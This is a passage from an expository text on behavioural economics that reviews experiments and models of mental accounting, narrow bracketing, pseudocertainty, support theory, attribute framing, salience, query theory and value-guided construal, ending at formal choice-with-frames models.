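Thaler and the psychologist Eric Johnson tested the broader hypothesis in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). They asked people whether two events would be better on the same day or some time apart, assuming that events are easier to combine when they happen together. People preferred to have gains some time apart, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also preferred to have losses apart, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they would want both on the same day. A loss seems to make people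 more sensitive to the next one, and they cannot simply combine the two to reduce the pain.

Their gambling experiments supported the same conclusion. People who had just lost money became less willing to take a bet that could increase the loss, unless it offered a chance to break even. If they had been free to add the new loss to the old one, the new loss should have hurt less, because the value function flattens as losses grow. So people do group outcomes, but circumstances largely determine how, and the desire for a more comfortable grouping has only a limited influence.

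The best field evidence on mental accounts comes from petrol purchases. In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013), the economists Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro used American households' purchase records to study the choice between regular and premium petrol. The prices of the grades tend to rise and fall together, so the extra cost of premium stays about the same. When petrol prices rise, a household that treats all its money alike should therefore respond only to being slightly poorer, by economising a little on everything.

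Households switched to regular petrol far more than their loss of income could explain, but their choices of milk and orange juice showed no comparable change. In late 2008, when the recession reduced incomes but petrol became cheaper, drivers moved back towards premium. A household with a fixed sum in mind for petrol would behave this way. Hastings and Shapiro found that a simple model of such budgets fitted well, although models based on loss aversion and on what catches the buyer's attention also explained parts of the pattern. The evidence that households do not treat money as interchangeable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they keep one particular kind of account.

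### Two decisions on the same page

People also separate decisions. Narrow bracketing means deciding each of several choices on its own, without combining their consequences. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by giving 150 students two decisions at once and telling them to look at both before answering:

- Gains: 240 dollars for certain, or a 25% chance of 1,000 dollars.
- Losses: a certain loss of 750 dollars, or a 75% chance of losing 1,000.

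In the choice between gains, 84% took the sure 240, while 87% took the gamble in the choice between losses. Prospect theory predicts both majority choices if people evaluate each decision separately. In its 1992 formula, with unweighted probabilities, the sure gain has a value of 124 and the risky gain 109, while the sure loss has a value of −763 and the risky loss −737.

The two decisions together determine how much money a student ends up with. 73% of the students chose the sure gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, the risky gain with the sure loss, which gives a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, and so is 10 dollars better in either case. When another 86 students saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

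Someone who takes the sure 240 dollars gives up 10 dollars on average to avoid a risk, but then accepts a risk of the same size in the other decision for no extra money. Her mistake is to give up the 10 dollars without reducing her overall risk. The proportions also suggest that the students hardly connected the decisions. If 84% choose the sure gain and 87% choose the risky loss, and neither choice affects the other, about 73% will choose both, which matches the share that did.

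### Who is exposed to the mistake

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that the trap arises under much more general conditions than a switch from caution with gains to risk-taking with losses. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is the difference between a lottery's average payoff and the sure sum that a person finds equally good. Suppose that adding the same amount to every prize in some lottery changes her risk premium by more than *d* dollars. If she brackets narrowly, then there is a pair of unrelated decisions, each between two options, in which she will choose a combination that is worse by *d* dollars than another she could have had.

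The proof shows how to build the trap, which works even on someone who never faces a loss. For example, a person might value a sum of money at its square root and apply this rule to each decision separately. An even chance of 0 or 100 dollars is worth 25 dollars to her, so she will accept a sure 26 instead. An even chance of 300 or 400 dollars is worth just over 348 dollars to her, so she will turn down a sure 348. After both decisions, she has an even chance of 326 or 426 dollars. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of 348 or 448 dollars, 22 dollars more in either case.

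She goes wrong by paying a lot to avoid a risk when the sums are small and very little to avoid an identical risk when they are large. Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion escape. Their willingness to pay to avoid a given risk stays the same however much money is added to every outcome, and their utility function has the form

*v*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*rx*), with *r* above zero for someone who dislikes risk,

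or is a straight line for someone who is indifferent to it. Few economists think that this describes people well. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that people don't need to ignore their other decisions completely. If someone gives even a little weight to each decision's separate value, and that value does not have the special form, some pair of decisions will catch her.

It was already known that a clever opponent could exploit a narrow bracketer with bets on related events. The theorem is more worrying because the lotteries can be independent of one another, as most risks in a person's life roughly are. But it proves only that such pairs of decisions exist, not how often people face them or how much they lose.

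### How often people fall for it

Tversky and Kahneman repeated their experiment with real money, dividing the sums by 50 and playing out the choices of one participant in ten. Of 126 people, 60% chose the dominated pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker ran a stricter test at University College London. They told participants a day in advance that they would receive 22 pounds for coming, so that losses would feel like their own money. They then paid everyone in the paid groups according to the outcomes of both decisions. They also put the problem to a representative sample of Americans, with imaginary dollars.

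| Experiment | Participants | Chose the dominated pair | Chose the pair that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two separate decisions* | | | |
| Tversky and Kahneman, large imaginary sums | 150 | 73% | 3% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, small sums, some paid | 126 | 60% | 6% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, small paid sums | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, small imaginary sums | 44 | 34% | 9% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, large imaginary sums | 48 | 54% | 8% |
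| Rabin and Weizsäcker, American survey, large imaginary sums | 88 | 66% | 3% |
| *Combinations already added up* | | | |
| Tversky and Kahneman, large imaginary sums | 86 | 0% | 100% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, small paid sums | 45 | 0% | 38% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, American survey, large imaginary sums | 86 | 6% | 24% |

The share choosing the dominated pair varies a good deal, and in London it was much lower than in the original experiment. This does not mean that the rest combined their decisions. In the paid London group, 40% took both gambles, which a person could do under either kind of bracketing if she liked risk enough. Payment made little difference when the sums were small, since the gap between 28% and 34% is well within chance. The clearest result is the effect of adding up the options, which almost eliminated the mistake. (Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants chose among all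 four combinations, so the two columns do not add up to 100%.)

Displaying the combined options did not always help as much. In another problem from the survey, people chose whether to accept an even chance of losing 500 dollars or winning 600, and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or breaking even. The opposite choices give an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning 100, which is better. About half the respondents chose the dominated pair when the decisions were separate, and 29% did when they saw the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for the 29%. Narrow bracketing can't be the reason, because the options had already been combined for them.

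From all the survey answers, they estimated that people made about 89% of the choices by narrow bracketing. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same taste for risk, which is certainly false. But even if every respondent could have had different tastes, broad bracketing could account for at most a third of the choices in the two groups they compared. People who were good at mathematics were not reliably better at combining decisions.

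### Testing the rule itself

Choosing the dominated pair shows that someone failed to combine two decisions, but not that she treated them as wholly separate. Choosing one of the other pairs doesn't show how she grouped them. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, therefore designed experiments in which people's choices could rule out either combining the decisions or treating them separately. About 100 people took part in each of three experiments. In the first they divided money between two equally likely events, in the second they divided money between two strangers, and in the third they bought imaginary apples and oranges.

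The shopping experiment is the easiest to follow. Participants earned

0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)² dollars,

so they wanted a good supply of both fruits. In one round they had 30 tokens for a shop where each fruit cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. A narrow bracketer does as well as she can in each shop. She buys 5 apples and 5 oranges in one and 4 apples and 6 oranges in the other, which makes 9 apples and 11 oranges and pays 15.96 dollars. A broad bracketer buys only apples where both fruits cost the same and only oranges where they are cheaper. She ends up with 10 apples and 12 oranges, one more of each, and earns 17.56 dollars.

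In the other two experiments, Ellis and Freeman did not know the participants' tastes, so they tested whether choices were consistent. They presented some budgets twice, once alone and once next to another budget that counted towards the same payment. A narrow bracketer should divide the money the same way both times, while a broad bracketer should adjust to the other budget. Allowing for two small slips, between 40% and 43% of participants in each experiment passed every test of narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 15% passed every test of broad bracketing. Roughly half failed both, either because they used another rule or because they chose carelessly.

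Ellis and Freeman then assigned each person to the rule that best predicted their choices, after correcting for how easily vague rules fit almost any set of choices. In the published version, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024), narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%. Narrow bracketing looks more like a shortcut that people either take or don't than a mild bias that everyone shares.

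In the earlier draft, broad bracketing best described 28% of participants in the shopping task, 10% of those dividing money between strangers and 3% of those dividing it between events. The last two tasks used identical numbers, so arithmetic cannot explain the difference between them. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may be more willing to combine decisions when a task looks like a problem with a correct answer than when it looks like a matter of taste. They had not predicted this, and it needs a separate test.

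People can also bracket narrowly over time. Suppose a person counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and someone offers her an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. Ignoring the curvature of the value function, one such bet has a value of 100 − 112.5 = −12.5, so she refuses. Two of them together give a 25% chance of winning 400, a 50% chance of winning 100 and a 25% chance of losing 200. Their value is 100 + 50 − 112.5 = 37.5, so she accepts. If she considers the bets one by one, she will turn down both. Ellis and Freeman cite a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw the results period by period than when they had to commit for three periods.

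### Certainty that depends on luck

Chance events can be grouped too. In the two-stage game from the 1979 paper, people ignored the stage that both options shared. Tversky and Kahneman repeated the problem with smaller prizes and let one participant in ten play for money. They put each of three questions to a different group:

| Choice | Chose the 30 dollars | Chose the 45 dollars |
|---|---|---|
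| 30 dollars for certain, or an 80% chance of 45 | 78% | 22% |
| The same choice, made in advance, if the player survives a first stage with a 25% chance | 74% | 26% |
| A 25% chance of 30 dollars, or a 20% chance of 45 | 42% | 58% |

The two-stage game gives the same overall chances as the single draw at the bottom of the table, but people answered as if they were choosing between a certain 30 dollars and a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect, because the 30 dollars are certain only for a player who reaches the second stage. Another 205 people answered all three questions without payment. According to the published counts, 40% of them chose 30 dollars in the two-stage game and 45 dollars in the single draw, while 10% did the opposite.

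Experts responded in the same way. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman described a survey of 72 Californian physicians, who chose between two treatments for a tumour that had a 25% chance of being treatable. If it was treatable, the moderate treatment guaranteed 18 years of life, while the radical one gave an 80% chance of 30 years and a 20% chance of imminent death. In this version, 68% chose the moderate treatment. The same physicians were also given the overall chances, which were 25% for 18 years with the moderate treatment and 20% for 30 years with the radical one, and only 32% chose the moderate treatment.

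Regret does not seem to explain the pattern. It could be stronger in the two-stage game, because a player who reaches the second stage, gambles and loses knows that she could have had 30 dollars, whereas a player who loses a single draw may never find out what the other option would have given her. But when Tversky and Kahneman used numbered tickets, so that players would always learn what they had missed, the effect was just as strong.

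Sellers of protection can exploit pseudocertainty. They can describe a policy that covers fire but not flood as complete protection against fire, although it only reduces the chance of losing the house. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as effective in half of all cases.

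Merging the stages into a single draw removes the apparent certainty, but it does not show which answer is better. In the problem with two decisions, everyone could see that one pair was worse once the sums were added up. Here, Tversky and Kahneman thought it unclear which preference a person should give up. One argument for the two-stage version is that it leads people to obey the independence condition of expected utility theory, which many of the same people break when given the merged odds.

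### Marbles that hide a better lottery

In the problem with two decisions, adding things up exposed the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman also found a case in which adding things up causes one. They asked 88 people to choose between two lotteries, each of which pays according to the colour of a marble drawn from a box:

| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
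| Option A | 0 | win 45 | win 30 | lose 15 | lose 15 |
| Option B | 0 | win 45 | win 45 | lose 10 | lose 15 |

Option B is at least as good for every colour and better for green and blue. All 88 people chose it. Another 124 people saw the same lotteries after the experimenters had merged the colours that paid the same amount:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, merged | 90%: 0 | 6%: win 45 | 1%: win 30 | 3%: lose 15 |
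| Option B, merged | 90%: 0 | 7%: win 45 | 1%: lose 10 | 2%: lose 15 |

This time 58% chose option A, even though one in ten participants would play for real money. The chances and prizes have not changed, but the columns no longer line up. A green marble now wins 30 dollars in one lottery and loses 10 in the other. Option A seems to offer two ways to win and one way to lose, and option B the reverse. Decision weights add to this effect, because people tend to give more weight to a 6% chance and a 1% chance listed separately than to a single 7% chance.

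This merging is the editing operation that Kahneman and Tversky had called combination. Here, anyone who merges the outcomes before comparing the two lotteries colour by colour can no longer see which is better. The merged form produces the effect in this problem, and showing people the full list of colours removes it. A general policy of showing people the shortest equivalent description would therefore lead many of them to choose the worse lottery.

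### Events that grow when people list their parts

In all these lotteries, the experimenters stated the chances. Outside the laboratory, people mostly have to judge them, and then the grouping of events affects the probabilities themselves. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained how in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which Tversky and Koehler call hypotheses. The judged probability that hypothesis *A* is true rather than its alternative *B* is

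*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* is the support for a hypothesis, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. If rain tomorrow has a support of 2 and a dry day has a support of 3, she judges the chance of rain to be 40%.

The theory's main assumption concerns what happens when someone unpacks a hypothesis *A* into separate parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, that cover the same event:

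*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) = *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

"Rain" and "drizzle, steady rain or a thunderstorm" might describe the same weather, but the list can remind someone of possibilities she had overlooked, or make them easier to imagine. If the list raises her support for rain from 2 to 3, while her support for no rain stays at 3, her estimate of the chance of rain rises from 40% to 50%. Her beliefs then violate description invariance before she has valued any outcome. A later model, partition-dependent expected utility, applies the same idea to choices.

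Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to various causes. On average, they gave natural causes a probability of 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths in the United States, so judging causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

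Professional knowledge doesn't remove the effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that car mechanics and laypeople gave a 22% probability that a car would not start for some reason other than the battery, fuel system or engine. When the researchers split this category into specific causes, its total probability rose to 44%.

Later experiments have limited the theory by showing that the effect of unpacking depends on which examples the description names. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking can lower an estimate if the list names only unusual examples. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease, presumably because the examples drew their attention away from heart disease and cancer.

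With the marbles, the full list of colours shows which lottery is better. A list of causes of death has no final form, because someone can always divide "other natural causes" further. Adding up the parts would make a person's estimates consistent, but she would still have to decide how finely to divide the event, and her estimate could change each time she divided it differently.

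## Which features people notice, and when they redescribe a problem

Naming particular causes of death directs attention to those causes, and naming one feature of an option has a similar effect. Minced beef that is 75% lean is also 25% fat, so a shop can print either figure on the label. When Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth tested the two labels in 1988, people who read "75% lean" judged the beef less greasy and better in quality than people who read "25% fat" did. The difference shrank after they tasted the beef.

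Psychologists call it attribute framing when a favourable or unfavourable description of one feature changes people's judgement of the whole object. The usual explanation is that "lean" on a meat label brings pleasant associations to mind and "fat" brings unpleasant ones, although shoppers may also infer something from the seller's choice of word. The curvature of prospect theory's value function can't explain the effect, because nobody is comparing a sure outcome with a gamble.

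The effect is typically small, about 0.26 standard deviations in Piñon and Gambara's meta-analysis, well below their figure for risky choices. At that size, the average person who reads the favourable label gives a higher rating than about 60% of those who read the unfavourable one. The 0.26 figure is an average across many different products and questions, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular label.

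### When the price stands out

Associations may explain why a label affects a judgement, but they don't determine how much one feature counts against another. Salience theory offers a rule for that. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, assume that a feature attracts attention when it differs a lot, in proportion, from the average of the available goods. One measure that fits their assumptions is

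σ(*a*, *ā*) = |*a* − *ā*| / (*a* + *ā*),

where *a* is the good's price or quality and *ā* is the average price or quality. If quality has the higher score, quality is salient for that good, and the buyer values it at

2/(1 + δ) × quality − 2δ/(1 + δ) × price.

If price is salient, the two weights swap. The number δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the buyer weighs both features equally, and the closer δ is to 0, the more she neglects the less salient feature.

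Their example is a choice between two wines. In a shop, a French syrah costs 20 dollars and an Australian shiraz 10. A restaurant adds 40 dollars to each, so they cost 60 and 50. The buyer thinks the French wine is 50% better. Suppose that it is worth 45 dollars to her and the Australian wine 30, and that δ is 0.6, which makes the weights 1.25 and 0.75:

| Place | Salient feature | Value of the French wine | Value of the Australian wine |
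|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Price | 0.75 × 45 − 1.25 × 20 = 8.75 | 0.75 × 30 − 1.25 × 10 = 10 |
| Restaurant | Quality | 1.25 × 45 − 0.75 × 60 = 11.25 | 1.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 50 = 0 |

She buys the Australian wine in the shop and the French wine in the restaurant. The French wine costs 10 dollars more in both places, but the difference looks large next to prices of 10 and 20 dollars and small next to prices of 50 and 60. With equal weights, she would have bought the French wine in the shop, where it is worth 25 dollars more to her than it costs. In the restaurant she would have ordered water, since both wines cost more than they are worth to her.

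The same rule offers another explanation of the calculator problem, in which people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a cheap calculator but not on an expensive one. The price's salience score is about nine times as high when the two prices are $10 and $15 as when they are $120 and $125.

Higher prices sometimes make people pay more attention to price. When petrol became more expensive, drivers switched to cheaper grades. Bordalo and his co-authors explain this by including expected prices in the average that people compare prices with. Diners expect a restaurant to charge more, but drivers facing an unexpected rise compare the new price with what they used to pay, so it stands out. This is plausible, but the theory, like prospect theory, then needs independent evidence of what people expected.

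The wine example is not a framing effect, because the restaurant changes the prices themselves, so the theory needs something else to account for wording. A later review, *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022), lists three things that make a feature salient: contrast with the alternatives, surprise, and prominence, which is how readily a feature comes to the senses or to memory. Wording affects choice through prominence. A description in terms of lives saved makes the survivors prominent, and an advertisement that mentions a fund's returns but not its risks makes the returns prominent. A true statement can therefore lead to a worse decision, as in the review's example of a salesman who correctly tells a customer that a phone can break and then sells him overpriced insurance.

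### Asking the questions in a different order

People can also think of features that no one has shown them. In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan set out query theory, which holds that people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. Answering the first question makes it harder to think of answers to the next, so the order of the questions affects the value people arrive at.

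They applied this to the endowment effect, the finding that people who own an object, such as a mug, usually demand much more money for it than other people would pay for it. Prospect theory attributes the gap to loss aversion, because an owner who sells loses the mug. According to query theory, owners first ask why they should keep the mug, and think of its good points. People without a mug first ask why they should prefer the money, and by the time they consider the mug, fewer of its good points occur to them.

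Johnson and his colleagues first asked people to list their thoughts, and found that owners and non-owners listed different ones, in a different order. They then told participants which kind of reason to list first. The gap between the two groups' prices appeared when each group followed its usual order and disappeared when both followed the opposite order. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who owned nothing.

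The experiment shows that the order of thoughts can affect a price. It doesn't rule out loss aversion, since the prospect of a loss could make owners think first about keeping the mug. Telling people to start with the good points may also have suggested that those points mattered most.

### Accepting the wording

An owner who lists a mug's good points supplies part of the description herself. Kahneman thought people rarely do this when someone else has already worded the problem. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), he wrote that the basic principle of framing is "the passive acceptance of the formulation given". On this view, people who read that a programme will save 200 of 600 people don't work out that 400 will die, although they easily could. If he is right, framing effects should persist among people who like to think, have a lot at stake or know the subject.

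In 2003, Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir measured how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When each person saw only one wording, it influenced those who enjoyed thinking as much as everyone else. When people saw both wordings at different points in the study, those who enjoyed thinking gave more consistent answers. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found a similar pattern for scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Students with high scores were more consistent when they saw both versions of the disease problem, but when students saw only one, the wording affected high scorers almost as much as the others.

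The two designs measure different abilities. People who see both versions of a problem can notice that they are equivalent and adjust their second answer to fit the first. With only one version, they have to think of the other themselves, and even careful thinkers seem not to do that. This supports Kahneman's claim about what people do unprompted, but it also shows that thoughtful people don't just rely on the original wording once they have an alternative.

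Larger rewards might give people a reason to look for another description of a problem. In 2002, Anton Kühberger, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Josef Perner found that imaginary choices matched real ones, with both small and large payoffs. Benjamin Enke and colleagues later raised the stakes much further, offering students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that commonly mislead people, such as making an estimate after seeing an irrelevant number. The students took about 40% longer but hardly did any better. None of the problems was a standard framing task, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that extra effort helps little when people don't know how to use it.

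The physicians who chose between surgery and radiation were influenced by the wording despite their expertise. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the wording of a version of the disease problem affected professional philosophers as much as it affected other academics, even though philosophers are trained to ask whether two cases really differ. Philosophers who said they already knew about such effects were no less susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect.

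### Economists and a late fee

The best evidence that expertise can help comes from *Are experimental economists prone to framing effects?* (Gächter, Orzen and colleagues, 2009), which studied people who had submitted papers to a 2006 meeting of experimental economists in Nottingham. They all received an email reminding them to register, and they all faced the same prices, with registration costing 50 dollars more after 10 July. Half of the emails described the difference as a discount for early registration, and the other half as a penalty for late registration.

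This is the kind of test that the petrol station example lacks, because only the label changed. The 120 participants did not know that they were in an experiment, and they were paying a real bill. Prospect theory predicts that more of them will register early to avoid a penalty than to gain a discount. Gächter and colleagues reported the following results, with the counts worked out here from their percentages:

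| | Registered early, discount wording | Registered early, penalty wording |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 12 of 18 (67%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| Senior participants | 38 of 43 (88%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 61 (82%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |

The wording made a difference of 26 percentage points among the students. Among the senior economists, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and well within what chance could produce. Gächter and his co-authors concluded that junior experimental economists are prone to framing effects but senior ones are not.

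The students' result depends on very few people, since only eight registered late. Its *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, was 0.045. If one of the six late students in the discount group had registered on time, the *p*-value would have been about 0.10. In the study's favour, a regression allowing for gender and location also found a significant difference between how the students and the senior participants responded to the wording.

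Seniority may also reflect differences other than expertise. The early fee was 145 dollars for students and 195 for everyone else, so the extra 50 dollars for registering late was a bigger share of a student's bill. Senior academics may also have been more likely to charge the fee to a grant, in which case neither word would have mattered much to them. The study shows that a label can affect how professionals spend real money, but it is weaker evidence that experience teaches people to ignore labels, especially as experience did not help the philosophers.

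### Choosing what to leave out

People don't notice everything in a problem, however. Someone crossing a room to reach the door ignores most of the furniture. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people control what they leave out and choose it sensibly. They call a simplified description a construal and compare it to a map. A cyclist and a driver need different maps of the same town, and neither could use a map that included every detail.

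In their theory, which they call value-guided construal, the value of a construal *c* is

VOR(*c*) = *U*(π*c*) − *C*(*c*).

Here π*c* is the best plan for the simplified problem, *U*(π*c*) is how well that plan works in the real problem, and *C*(*c*) is the number of details the person keeps in mind. VOR stands for "value of representation". The distinction between the simplified and the real problem is essential because someone who forgets about the sofa can make a plan that is excellent for a room without a sofa but fails in the real room.

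Ho and his colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a screen. Participants moved a dot around obstacles to a goal and lost one point for every step. Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct route, and the way round takes 14 steps. A person who leaves that obstacle out of her construal will plan to go straight through it and get stuck. If she includes it, the construal is worth −14 − 1 = −15, ignoring a small discount that the model applies to later steps. If she also includes an obstacle in a far corner, her route stays the same but the value falls to −16. She should therefore include only the first obstacle.

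In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and, after each maze, rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. Such ratings depend on people's memory of their own attention, so a second experiment used a stricter test. The obstacles disappeared as soon as people started to move, and afterwards they had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. Some obstacles in these mazes were far from the best route but important for finding it. People tended to remember obstacles that mattered to the plan, even when they were far from the route, so they had not simply noticed whatever was close to their path.

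The researchers also tested whether relevant obstacles might just be easier to see, or easier to remember after moving past them. They showed the same patterns to 88 new participants who had a different task and no route to plan. Another 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The theory still helped to explain what the planners remembered after the researchers allowed for what these two groups remembered. In a further version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it, and they looked more often and for longer at the obstacles that were relevant according to the theory.

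The researchers also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and several methods of searching for a path. On all nine measures, leaving out value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence that planning affects what people attend to, but it doesn't explain how they find a good construal. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible construals, and the researchers' program solved the maze under each one, which is far more work than solving the full maze once. Ho and his colleagues present the calculation as a standard for judging people's construals, and don't settle how people approximate it.

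The mazes were also simple. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to driving, where the details are the other vehicles on the road. A driver overtaking a car could think only about that car, but she might then crash into another one in the passing lane, so including the second car in her plan is worth the extra effort.

The maze experiments are compatible with Kahneman's claim about passivity, because a person could be good at ignoring irrelevant obstacles and still never think of rewording a sentence. The people in the experiments selected from details that were all in front of them, while someone who turns "200 will be saved" into "400 will die" has to produce a detail that the description left out.

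Value-guided construal might explain why people passively accept the description they are given. Rewording a problem takes effort, and in an imaginary choice about a disease it brings no reward, so leaving the wording alone could be sensible. If so, framing effects should weaken when real money is involved, but Kühberger and his colleagues found no sign of this. A defender of the theory could reply that people don't look for another wording because they have no reason to expect it to change their answer. But the defender would then have to give up the assumption that people know what a better description is worth.

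### Recognising the kind of problem

In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) propose that people first decide what kind of problem they are facing by comparing it, from memory, with problems they have solved before, and that this determines which features they attend to. Similarly, a symbol halfway between an A and an H looks like an A when it appears between C and T, and like an H when it appears between T and E.

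Their main example is a jar of jam. In a supermarket aisle, the jam reminds a shopper of buying groceries, so she concentrates on the price. In a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, it reminds her of eating breakfast at home, and she concentrates on the quality. If *q* is the jam's quality, *p* its price, η the value of a dollar to her and α a number below 1, she values the jam at

α*q* − η*p* when she sees the choice as buying, and *q* − αη*p* when she sees it as consuming.

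Suppose the quality is worth 5 dollars to her, the price is 4 dollars, α is 0.5 and η is 1. If she sees the jam as a purchase, its value is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and she leaves it on the shelf. If she sees it as a treat, its value is 5 − 2 = 3, and she buys it, even though the jam, the price and her tastes are the same.

Past experience affects which view she takes. Bordalo and his colleagues place each situation on a scale from 0, typical of buying, to 1, typical of consuming. If buying and consuming are equally familiar to her, she switches views at 0.5. In their example, if buying is only 10% more familiar, she doesn't switch until 0.85. Someone who grew up poor may therefore keep attending to prices after she becomes rich, because she has so often had to. The usual economic explanation would be that a dollar is still worth more to her than to other people.

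In this theory, wording is one of several influences on this first step. If news reports describe people falling ill from a few contaminated jars, the shopper may stop thinking about groceries and start thinking about what it would be like to eat bad jam. She then neglects both the low probability of contamination and the price, so a discount will have little effect on her. The theory also predicts that people will be more cautious about "a 20% chance of winning 100 dollars" if the description adds "and nothing otherwise". Prospect theory predicts no change, so DeKay and Dou's results on incomplete descriptions fit the newer theory better.

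The best evidence for the recognition step comes from probability problems in which people have to combine how common something is with how reliable a clue about it is. Many people use only one of the two numbers. Bordalo and his colleagues cite earlier experiments in which many people switched from the first number to the second when the story changed from balls in urns to taxis in a city, although the statistics were identical. A general tendency to underweight one of the numbers would not produce this switch.

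But the theory takes the categories as given, so a researcher could explain any result by inventing a new category for it. Bordalo and his colleagues use four categories, two for shopping and two for statistical problems. They argue that researchers can avoid inventing categories to fit results by measuring people's past experiences and how similar two situations seem to them. If those measurements predict choices, they will also help to settle who supplies the description, since a seller chooses the jar and the words on the label, but what they remind a shopper of depends on her own past.

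### Odds on paper and odds from experience

People who learn the odds by trying the options, instead of reading a description, may have no wording to accept. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared these two ways of learning in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group read descriptions of two options. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons, could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then made one choice that counted.

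When the options were a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4, 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had pressed the buttons. When the gamble was a 10% chance of 32, 48% of the readers took it, compared with only 20% of the button-pressers. In both problems, the readers acted as if they gave more weight to the gamble's rarer outcome than those who learned from experience. That outcome was winning nothing in the first problem and winning 32 in the second.

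But the two groups didn't have the same information. The button-pressers typically stopped after about 15 presses in total. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a prize that appears one time in ten. As far as she knows, there is no prize, so preferring the certain 3 doesn't mean she is underrating a rare one. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such small samples, together with ordinary prospect theory, could explain the results. Tim Rakow, Kelly Demes and Ben Newell tested this in 2008 by giving some people a written summary of exactly what other people had seen. With the information matched, most of the gap disappeared.

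In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the outcomes in nearly their true proportions. Bordalo and his colleagues suggest that attention explains part of the difference. A written description makes a rare outcome as prominent as a common one, whereas someone who learns the outcomes by pressing a button sees the rare one only occasionally.

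Only the part that remains after matching the samples could count as a framing effect, and even that is uncertain. A person who has pressed a button a hundred times knows what it has paid so far but can't be sure it will never pay anything else. Someone who reads a complete list of outcomes and their odds doesn't have that doubt.

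## Formal models that include the description

Prospect theory and the theories of attention offer explanations of why a description affects a choice. The models in this section address a more general problem, which is how to represent such choices without contradiction. In the standard notation, a contradiction arises when a driver's choice depends on the petrol station's sign. The models avoid it by redefining what a person chooses from.

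### A menu and a frame

The simplest change is to add the description to the choice function as a second input, alongside the menu. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) defines an extended choice function *c*(*A*, *f*), which gives the option a person chooses from menu *A* under frame *f*. The driver's behaviour becomes *c*(*A*, discount) = card and *c*(*A*, surcharge) = cash, which is no more contradictory than choosing differently from two menus.

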